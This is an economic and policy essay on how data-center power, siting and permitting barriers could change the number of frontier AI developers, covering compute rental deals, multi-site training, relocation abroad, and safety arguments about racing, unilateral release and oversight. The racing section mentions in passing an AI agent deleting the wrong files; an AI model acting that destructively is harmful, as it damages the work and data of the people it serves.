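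Companies' choices are consistent with these calculations. Modo Energy puts the full cost of electricity from on-site gas engines at $125 per megawatt-hour, compared with $66 from the grid. At full load the difference is $517 million per gigawatt a year, which is almost exactly the doubled price considered above and only 2–6% of what the computing earns. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site generating equipment for AI data centers. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that developers plan their own gas plants because of the "huge financial rewards" of getting power quickly.

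Besides losing money, a frontier developer whose project is delayed can fall behind competitors that keep growing. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A campus designed to match the record would have about 30% of the record capacity by then if it opened a year late. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If a developer released a new model a year late, customers might already be able to download a better one for free.

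If every developer waited equally long, none would fall behind the others, but all would have higher costs. The entry model gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose the market supports exactly five developers. A 5% rise in their fixed cost, as from doubled electricity prices, reduces the number to about 4.9, which would probably remove nobody. Leaving a full campus idle for a year adds 24% to the up-front cost and reduces the number to about 4.4, which could remove one developer. The idle year is an extreme case, because companies try not to take delivery of chips before the power is ready.

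Delays usually hurt a startup more than a hyperscaler. A hyperscaler whose new building has no power can install the racks elsewhere and pay the interest from its other businesses. A startup that had borrowed the full $47 billion would owe over $300 million a month in interest while it had nothing to sell.

### Chips, money and researchers

Even a company with a powered site needs chips, and few companies make them. Akimitsu finds that one company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, and that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that a Vera Rubin rack costs nearly twice as much as the previous model, which cost about $4 million.

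Memory accounts for about $2 million of that price, more than five times as much as a year earlier. For a one-gigawatt campus, memory comes to about $7 billion, of which nearly $6 billion is due to the increase. One year's rise in memory costs therefore added more to the cost of the campus than ten years of electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports that Bernstein expects the newest memory to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027 and Nvidia to pass the cost on to its customers.

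Chip suppliers have raised their prices, which suggests that powered sites are not the only bottleneck. If they were, unsold chips would pile up and suppliers would have to cut prices. But Huang has said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy, according to Works in Progress. Chips and powered sites are probably both scarce, in different places and at different times. In that case, faster permits would add some computing power, but developers would soon run into the limit on chips. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI models' output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it is growing three- to fourfold.

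Money is a barrier even for the richest companies. Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers would spend $770 billion on capital expenditures in 2026, and that this spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A developer that rents a gigawatt on a long contract avoids the up-front cost of $47 billion but still pays $10 billion or more a year. Doubled electricity prices would add about half a billion dollars to that annual cost. Probably few organizations could raise the $10 billion but not the extra half billion.

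Revenue determines which developers can keep paying for chips, sites and power. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company signed several large deals for more computing capacity in April. A newcomer has no such revenue until it has a good model, so it must persuade investors to fund the whole attempt up front.

Researchers are scarce too. Epoch AI describes how Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages. Meta had sites, chips and money in 2025, but it was still trying to catch up in May 2026. Microsoft and Amazon still have no leading model. These three companies are good evidence that powered sites are not enough to reach the frontier.

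In the engineering survey *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, Cruzes (2026) argues that capital alone does not determine where companies can build AI data centers, because substations, cooling systems and permits take much longer than buying computers. The argument is convincing for regions, since a country with a weak grid cannot quickly host large training runs however much it spends. But that country's companies may still be able to train frontier models in data centers elsewhere.

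### How far growth alone could concentrate computing power

Epoch AI's illustration of how the leaders' share could grow has no permitting barrier in it. It starts with OpenAI and Anthropic together using 20% of the world's AI computing power, at the top of its estimate of 15–20% for the end of 2025. They quadruple their computing power each year, as OpenAI had been doing, while the world's total triples. Their share after t years is then

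20% × (4/3)^t.

The two developers' combined share rises from 20% to 27% after one year, doubles in about two and a half years, reaches 47% after three and passes 80% within five. If the two were the same size, their contribution alone to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would rise from 200 points at the start to about 3,550 after five years, nearly twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

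Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the quadrupling probably could not continue for five years. Once the leaders used most of the world's chips, their chip use could not grow much faster than the world's total. To keep quadrupling, they would need the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks such spending growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

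A falling share also doesn't necessarily mean that other developers have too little computing power. If the world's total tripled every year, the 16% left for everyone else after five years would be about 38 times all the AI computing power in use at the start. Others could then train models far more capable than today's, although the two leaders would presumably be further ahead.

The illustration shows that a modest difference in growth rates is enough to concentrate computing power. It does not rule out an effect from friction, because the growth rates come from years when developers were already waiting for permits and grid connections. Friction may have slowed some of the smaller companies, and it may also have slowed the leaders, who needed the most new sites.

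### Looking for a developer that friction stopped

There appears to be no documented case of an organization that had the money, chips and researchers to train a frontier model but gave up because it could not build or rent a powered site. Such a case would isolate the effect of siting, power and permitting problems. Korinek and Vipra link the withdrawals of Inflection AI and others in 2024 to the rising cost of keeping up, not to a shortage of sites.

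xAI is the closest case to a developer being stopped by a lack of power, but it still built its data center. Works in Progress reports that xAI's first Memphis site could draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it came online in 2024. xAI had the chips and the money, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines and ran the site partly off-grid for months. SemiAnalysis reports that the company built the 100,000-chip cluster in four months.

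xAI also needed regulators to cooperate. For its second data center, just inside Tennessee, it put the power plant across the state line in Mississippi. Holbrook and colleagues write that Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months as temporary equipment without an air permit, a decision that opponents are challenging in federal court. The state approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant in March 2026. A company with the same money in a stricter state might have waited a year or more for its permit.

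Individual projects that failed are easier to find. Holbrook and colleagues report that a secondary market for turbines is emerging because some buyers placed firm orders for projects that then failed. Those projects' owners were not necessarily AI developers, and the intended tenants may have moved to other sites.

The lack of a documented case is weaker evidence than it seems, because a startup that never raised money leaves little public record. Investors might have turned it down because it had no powered site, but outsiders would see only that it failed to get funding. Founders' and lenders' records of rejected deals would help, especially if they included the reason. It would also help to compare startups that had similar funding and chip orders but had planned, before the Texas freeze, to build their first sites in different states. If those that planned to build in Texas gave up more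 often, friction would be the likely cause.

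## Renting, splitting runs and building abroad as ways around the barriers

A company that can't get permits or a grid connection for its own site may still be able to rent a data center that is already running, divide a training run among several smaller sites, or build in another country. It can also accept being some months behind the leaders, which takes much less computing power.

### Renting a site that already has power

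OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier mostly on rented computing power. The landlord deals with zoning, permits and the utility, so a tenant that moves into a running data center skips those steps. In return, frontier developers pay Amazon, Microsoft and Google a margin of 30% or more for computing, according to Fortune (2026). At a 30% margin, computing that costs the landlord $10 billion costs the tenant about $14.3 billion. The extra $4.3 billion is about eight times what doubling the electricity price would add to the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt campus.

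Anthropic's 2026 deal with SpaceX is the clearest case of a developer renting computing power to relieve a shortage. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It ran short of computing power and had to limit how much customers could use its models. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's first data center in Memphis, and expected to have more than 300 megawatts within a month, instead of waiting years for a new site.

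The deal then grew. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms that each company disclosed.

| Source of the terms | Capacity | Price | When either side can first give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement, May 6 | Colossus 1, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips | – | – |
| SpaceX's prospectus, June 12 | About 325,000 chips at both Colossus sites | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | After three months |
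| Anthropic's prospectus, October 26 | Full delivery expected in December | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, up to $120.5 billion in total | January and March 2027, under two agreements |

The June price is $15 billion a year and the October price is about $37 billion. Very few companies could pay either. At the full rate, Anthropic will owe SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, or 55% of Anthropic's revenue from July to September. Epoch AI suspected in May that Anthropic was paying a large premium. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since told investors it bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, at a significantly higher price than it pays under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not name the seller, but SpaceX's largest customer paid SpaceX about the same amount that quarter, and Bloomberg identified that customer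 as Anthropic.

SpaceX had its own reasons to rent Colossus 1 to a competitor. Fortune cites an estimate that SpaceX's Grok models earned less than $1 billion a year, too little to fill the site. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the site was also hard to use for training. It had an aging network and several generations of Nvidia chips, and engineers ran into network delays when they tried to link it to two campuses more than 10 miles away. A developer with a popular model and a newer network might have kept the capacity.

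The deal shows that a developer can quickly get computing power it did not build, even from a direct competitor. But the deal did not add to the world's supply, because Anthropic gained what SpaceX's own lab gave up. If permits and power limit the total, renting moves the available capacity to whoever can pay the most.

Renting could also reduce the number of frontier developers, because an owner may find it more profitable to rent out its computing power than to train models. SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), and Elon Musk has warned that this might be more profitable than developing new AI. If SpaceX gave up on frontier models, the United States would lose one of its five leading developers even though the Memphis sites already have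 power.

### What a tenant still depends on

A tenant can lose its capacity when a contract ends. From early 2027, SpaceX can give 90 days' notice and take back the chips it rents to Anthropic. The original GPT-4 took about that long to train. SpaceX told regulators in June that it could easily find other customers because frontier computing power was so scarce. That scarcity would also make it hard for Anthropic to replace the capacity. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it, and Anthropic warns investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports.

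Leasing a data center that hasn't been built doesn't remove the permitting risk. Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments, about $213.8 billion is for arrangements that a party can terminate or that depend on conditions such as the supplier's financing, facilities or regulatory approvals. One contract, worth $34.9 billion, ends if the neocloud Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion before October 2027. Permitting problems would therefore reduce its supply mostly after that, which fits the forecasts that 2028 is much less certain than 2027.

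Anthropic can spread this risk across many suppliers. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this gives it more room for error than a smaller lab, but distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that is "powered, permitted and online". A smaller lab might rely on one or two landlords and so be exposed much as a company with a single site is.

Tenants also help landlords meet utilities' demands. Some of Anthropic's power and data center contracts run for 20 years, and it has guaranteed one US landlord's power purchase contract for up to $500 million, according to Global Data Center Hub. A startup with little revenue couldn't offer the same help.

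Newcomers can rent from neoclouds instead of the largest companies, but neoclouds may have trouble borrowing. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers, and predicted that many of the more than 200 neoclouds would fail or merge. Musk has a stake in the matter because SpaceX competes with these companies. But Anthropic also warns that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing and might deliver late or not at all without it.

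A smaller developer can still rent a useful amount of computing power. Reflection AI's contract with SpaceX costs $150 million a month through 2029, for a total of $6.3 billion (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Anthropic's June terms worked out to about $3,850 per chip per month. At that price, Reflection could rent about 39,000 chips, which is more than twice as many as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B in 2024 but only an eighth as many as Anthropic was renting from SpaceX alone.

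### Training one model at several sites

The chips in a training run exchange results after every round, so it is simplest to put them all in one place. A developer that cannot get enough power at one site can put a full copy of the model at each of several sites, train each copy on different text, and periodically combine what the copies have learned.

In the standard method, the sites combine their results after every round. Each site sends one number per parameter, usually stored in 16 bits. For Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, that is about 6.5 trillion bits. The table shows how long one transfer takes, ignoring overhead, for this model and for one with 12 billion parameters.

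| Connection | Speed | 12 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical home upload | 60 megabits per second | 53 minutes | 30 hours |
| Link between regions, low end | 2 gigabits per second | 96 seconds | 54 minutes |
| Link between regions, high end | 5 gigabits per second | 38 seconds | 22 minutes |
| Dedicated fiber over 83 km | 136 terabits per second | 0.001 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

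A round takes seconds, so with ordinary links the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. The last row describes a link that the cloud company WhiteFiber uses to join two data centers, according to WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026). WEKA helped build the system and is advertising it, but the speed it reports would be enough for the standard method. A signal makes the round trip in 0.9 milliseconds and would take about a fifth of that over 10 miles, so distance alone probably doesn't explain SpaceX's trouble at Colossus 1. The old network and mismatched chips are more likely causes.

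Large companies can buy such links. Microsoft has signed more than $10 billion of contracts with fiber companies to connect its data centers, according to an analyst quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. This is another fixed cost that a hyperscaler can bear far more easily than a startup.

A cheaper way to split a training run is to have the sites communicate less often. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets each site train alone for a number of rounds before sending only the total change in its parameters. The system then averages the changes from all sites and sends back an updated model. If the sites train alone for too long, their copies of the model drift apart and the average becomes less useful, so the developer has to balance learning quality against the amount of communication.

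A newer version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also lets the sites train without waiting for each other. A failure at one site doesn't halt the rest, and sites with older chips can run at their own pace. In an experiment, it trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions on links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method needed 236 times less bandwidth than the standard method and matched the quality of training in a single data center.

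The savings look large enough to matter for bigger models. Suppose the sites combine their results every 24 rounds, each round takes five seconds, and the system shortens each number to 4 bits. A site training a 405-billion-parameter model would then have two minutes to send 1.6 trillion bits. That requires a link of about 14 gigabits per second, a tiny fraction of what WhiteFiber's link carries. But the experiment used a model about a thirtieth the size of Llama 3 405B, so it is weak evidence about the quality of frontier models trained this way.

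Frontier developers have trained models across several sites, but they publish few details. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model in several data centers, though Transformer could not find out how many or how far apart they were. OpenAI confirmed that it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5, according to notes by the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood. These are the largest well-documented examples, and neither shows that a developer can spread a frontier run over dozens of distant sites. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join clusters in different regions because single data centers can't supply enough power and cooling.

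Volunteers could in principle train a model over the open internet without building any data center. Epoch AI finds that such projects have been growing about 20-fold a year and are technically feasible at frontier scale, but it thinks they are unlikely to gather enough computing power to train a frontier model this decade.

### Staying under a megawatt threshold

Splitting a run could also help a company avoid rules that apply only to large sites. New York's moratorium covers data centers that need more than 50 megawatts. If cooling and electrical losses add 20%, a 49-megawatt site can power about 19,500 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or nearly 49,000 H100-equivalents. That is three times what Meta used to train Llama 3 405B, so a company could now repeat that run in New York at a site the moratorium doesn't cover.

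A frontier developer would need 21 sites of this size to reach one gigawatt, or 40 if each stayed within AEP Ohio's 25-megawatt limit. Each site would need land, a utility connection, staff and, where local rules required it, its own zoning approval. The saving on collateral might not be worth the trouble, although small connections are often easier to find on an existing grid. A startup that wanted 245 megawatts would need only five sites, and would have about a quarter of the computing power that Meta's frontier lab had at the end of 2025.

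The largest developers have more use for splitting runs among big sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could divide a 10-gigawatt run among a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. The sites would average more than 800 megawatts each, well above every threshold in the current rules. The developer would not have to find 10 gigawatts on one part of the grid, but would still need a dozen sets of permits.

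Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they turn to splitting training runs across sites. Meta's recent choices are consistent with that. It says the infrastructure behind its Muse models comes from Prometheus, a cluster it is building to gigawatt scale (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026, *Inside Prometheus*). For now, splitting runs gives companies that already have several large sites more freedom in how they use them, but it does much less for a newcomer that has none.

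### Building in another country

Llama 3 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a developer could train a model of that size in Asia and send it to the United States in 22 minutes over a 5-gigabit-per-second link. The developer would still need data centers to answer customers' requests, but these can be smaller and more spread out than the ones used for training.

The largest US companies have already chosen sites in many countries. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, used a language model to search company reports, policy documents and news for the plans of six of them. They project that more than 90% of these companies' AI computing capacity will be in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and describe the Middle East as an emerging location with tax incentives and little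 competition for land. These findings on location are more useful than their forecast of total electricity use, which is probably much too low. The forecast implies an average draw of at most 34 gigawatts for the six companies in 2030, while SemiAnalysis expects the United States alone to add 62 gigawatts in 2028.

Developers that build abroad still face constraints on power and permitting. Chen and colleagues estimate that data centers could take up nearly half of Ireland's generating capacity by 2030. Korolov (2026) notes in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that governments outside the United States have adopted moratoriums too. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and didn't resume until 2022, when it began to allow a limited number. Even where a grid has plenty of power, developers may not get permission to use it. Chen and colleagues rate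 Texas as one of the places best able to absorb new data centers, but its governor froze grid approvals for data centers a few months later.

The Gulf states offer fast approval and cheap energy, and in May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. But US developers need the US government's agreement to use sites there, because in 2023 it began requiring export licenses for advanced AI chips sent to the region. A company that goes to the Gulf to avoid county permitting therefore depends on the US Commerce Department and a foreign government. Large companies are better placed to negotiate with both, although a smaller developer can rent from a landlord that has already done so.

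Relocation is also slow. A developer that loses a site in Texas can't open one in Abu Dhabi the next month unless a building there is already under construction. Amazon has the widest geographic spread of the six companies, according to Chen and colleagues, so it and its tenants could move work abroad sooner than SpaceX, whose main sites are around Memphis.

Chinese developers face none of the US siting rules. They are mainly short of chips. If a US moratorium led American companies to buy fewer chips and prices fell, Chinese developers could benefit slightly, to the extent that export rules let them buy any.

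Barriers in the United States could therefore reduce the number of American frontier developers without reducing the number worldwide. Suppose a long national moratorium pushed out one of the five American leaders. If a Chinese lab or a developer based in the Gulf reached the frontier in the meantime, the world would still have about eight. A moratorium supported for safety reasons, to reduce the number of frontier developers, would instead have changed which countries they were in and left American regulators with authority over a smaller share of them.

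The effect would depend on how long American developers had to wait. SemiAnalysis expects local moratoriums to cause only a short delay, which would hardly change the ranking of countries.

### Catching up with less computing power

A developer that falls behind can still build capable models. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed models, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. The gap is about as large as the difference in capability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many organizations can therefore use a model close to the frontier without training one themselves, although they depend on someone else to train it and publish the parameters.

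The cost of a given level of capability also falls quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or by more than half every four months. This is the cost of running a model on the benchmark, so it mostly shows how cheaply people can use last year's capabilities, not how much it costs to train a model that reaches them.

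Data centers have grown so much that repeating an old training run can now take only a small part of one. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. A company could therefore repeat that run in the same time with about a seventieth of the site.

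Training at the frontier is harder because the leaders keep moving. Suppose the leaders' training runs use g times as much computing each year, and better methods let everyone get the same result with a times less. A developer that knows the same methods but has only 1/R of the leaders' computing power will then reach any given level later by

lag in years = ln R / ln(g × a).

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year. If g is 4 and a is assumed to be 3, a developer with a third of the leaders' computing power is about five months behind, and one with a tenth is about 11 months behind. A developer that lost two thirds of its planned capacity to a siting problem would therefore fall about five months behind, provided it could still pay its researchers and keep its customers. If its computing power stopped growing, R would quadruple each year and the lag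 would grow by almost seven months a year.

By the same formula, a four-month lag corresponds to a bit less than half of the leaders' computing power. The best Chinese labs probably have much less than that. They may use a larger share of their chips for training, have more efficient methods, or learn from the leaders' models.

In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. These contain reasoning that would have taken much more computing power to discover independently. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that it had used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model to train six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek did not have to repeat R1's training on each of them.

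Distillation can bring a lab close to the frontier but is a poor way to pass it, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. A leading developer can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping its best model for internal use. If infrastructure barriers slowed all the American developers by a year, a lab that relied on distilling their models would probably slow down too, so its four-month lag would not simply turn into an eight-month lead.

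## Safety arguments for fewer and larger developers

There are four main arguments that having fewer frontier developers would make AI safer. Fewer developers might race each other less recklessly. Fewer companies would be in a position to make a disastrous mistake. Governments could monitor them more easily, and each developer would have more money to spend on safety. Taken to the extreme, these arguments favor a single project, which the research group Forethought has argued against.

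### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

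A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 after a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much a team gains by skimping on safety. When µ is small, a reckless team can overtake much more capable ones, but when µ is large, the most capable team usually wins anyway.

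Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and this cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ/(en),

so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With more teams, each one is less likely to win, so it bears less of the cost of making its own AI dangerous. The gain from cutting corners stays the same.

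Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The values in the table come from their formulas with e = 0.5.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
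| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams make a disaster more likely in most of these cases. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is large (above about 3.8 in this comparison). Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Frontier developers publish benchmark results, and outsiders test their models, so each developer knows roughly how it compares with the others. The case in which teams know everyone's capability is therefore probably the closest to reality. In that case, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, or complete safety if the lead is larger than e. Extra teams raise the risk because they make a narrow lead more likely.

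But this also means the leader's safety depends only on the team directly behind it. Suppose five teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and e is 0.5. The leader's safety level is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. It stays at 20% if the weakest team drops out, but rises to 60% if the second team does, because the lead grows to 0.3. Infrastructure friction mostly threatens newcomers and financially weaker companies, so in this version of the model it would do little to raise the leader's safety level.

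Friction could also increase enmity. When teams know nothing about each other, the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e) appear in the formula only as a product. A fall from five teams to four therefore has no effect if enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.625. A moratorium that replaced an American developer with a Chinese one could plausibly have that result. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity directly, by building trust and working on joint projects, and reducing the number of teams by encouraging mergers.

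The model is highly simplified, with a single race, one winner and no government that can punish a reckless team. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. The objection holds for faults that customers notice, such as an AI agent deleting the wrong files, but customers have much less reason to care whether a model could help someone else build a weapon.

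There is some evidence that competition weakens precautions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a seven-expert panel's grading of nine AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that governments have not yet established a durable alternative. Four of the five leading American developers have therefore behaved much as the model predicts, though the model doesn't show whether they would have kept their pledges with three competitors instead of four.

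### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers that want only the common good can cause harm if any one of them can act alone. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, released a few imported rabbits, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to explain a general problem. Several people each estimate the value of some action, and each acts if the estimate is positive. Their estimates contain random errors. If the action is in fact harmful, it happens as soon as one person overestimates it by enough, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. When each of N people has a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one acts is

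1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose several developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging its model as safe. The chance that at least one of them releases its model is then 23% with five developers and 40% with ten.

The formula assumes that the developers' errors are independent, which is unlikely because developers use similar tests and training methods and hire from the same group of researchers. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies ran trials of how much its flagship model helps people do dangerous things, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. If a danger shows up only in such a trial, all nine could miss it.

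The table shows how much this matters when each developer still has a 5% chance of misjudging the model. In the middle column, half of that chance comes from a blind spot that misleads every developer at once, and the rest is independent across developers.

| Developers | Independent errors | Half the risk shared | All of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 12% | 5% |
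| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 8 | 34% | 21% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 5% |

Having fewer developers reduces risk less when developers tend to make the same errors. Going from five developers to four lowers the risk by about four percentage points if their errors are independent, by about two if half the risk is shared, and not at all if they always err together.

It is also hard to say who should count toward N. A developer that falls behind the frontier can still reach the same capability some months later, and could then release a model like the one the leaders held back. N therefore includes everyone within reach of the dangerous capability, including the Chinese labs. The curse is most serious for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the parameters once people have downloaded them, whereas a company can cut off access to a closed model.

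Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share information, defer to an existing institution or hold a vote. They do not propose reducing the number of people who can act. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the risks, and they settled on guidelines at a conference the next year. A vote among frontier developers would help far more than having one or two fewer of them. If five developers could release a model only by majority vote and their errors were independent, the chance of a wrong decision would be about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single developer acting alone. If half the risk were common to all five, it would be about 2.5%.

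Fewer developers would make a joint pause easier to negotiate, because any one participant could spoil it. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But they would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped under the same verifiable terms. If each company had a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all would agree would be 59% with five companies and 35% with ten. However, losing an American developer to siting problems would still leave the United States and China needing to reach an agreement, which is probably the hardest part.

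Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, as an objection to their own argument, that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who acted against the wishes of most of their contemporaries. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action too much. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to defend acting alone. The historical record is a reason to doubt a general rule against acting alone, but it is weaker evidence about releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe, where one failure could outweigh many successes.

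### Oversight

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power is the easiest part of AI development for governments to regulate. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, whereas chips are physical objects that officials can count, that owners can stop people from using, and that very few companies make. Large data centers are also hard to conceal because they cover a huge area, draw a lot of power, and need permits and power allocations. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide had more than 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023, and many of those were doing work unrelated to AI.

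Permits and power applications give regulators useful information even when none are refused. An application for 500 megawatts shows the government where a large site will be, roughly how big it is and when it may open. It usually doesn't identify the developer that will rent the site or the models that developer will train. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies and AI developers to report large training runs, which would provide much of that missing information.

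This argument supports having few large sites more than it supports having few developers. A government could inspect 40 campuses whether five developers used them or ten. More developers would mean more safety teams to question and more models to test, but a regulator could hire the extra staff for a tiny fraction of what one campus costs.

Siting, power and permitting obstacles could also make oversight harder. Sastry and colleagues warn that better methods of splitting a training run among data centers would make large runs harder to detect. Power shortages and size thresholds give developers a reason to use such methods. If a developer moves abroad, American inspectors may lose all access to it.

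Some laws cover only large companies. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A well-funded startup could train a powerful model with revenue below that threshold. Reflection AI, for example, is committed regardless of its revenue to spending $1.8 billion a year on computing under its contract with SpaceX.

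If only large companies could train frontier models, laws that apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue would cover all of them. But the five leading American developers, or the companies that own them, already have revenue far above that threshold, so losing one would not improve coverage. A legislature worried about well-funded startups with less revenue could base the threshold on computing power or spending instead, which would address the problem much more precisely than relying on a shortage of substations to keep them out.

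*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The White House has separately told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

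An effective approval system would make the number of developers matter much less. Suppose each developer independently had a 5% chance of misjudging a dangerous model as safe, and a regulator caught nine out of ten of these models. The chance that at least one got through would be 2.5% with five developers and 4.9% with ten. Ten developers with this regulator would be much safer than five without it. The regulator would catch fewer dangerous models if it relied on the same tests as the developers, because it would miss many of the same problems.

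### Money for safety

Safety research is largely a fixed cost. A program costing $500 million a year would take about 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of May 2026, but half the revenue of a developer that earned $1 billion. A company with a secure lead can also delay a release for further testing without losing its position. If siting, power and permitting costs left fewer developers with more revenue each, those developers could do more safety research and spend longer testing models before release.

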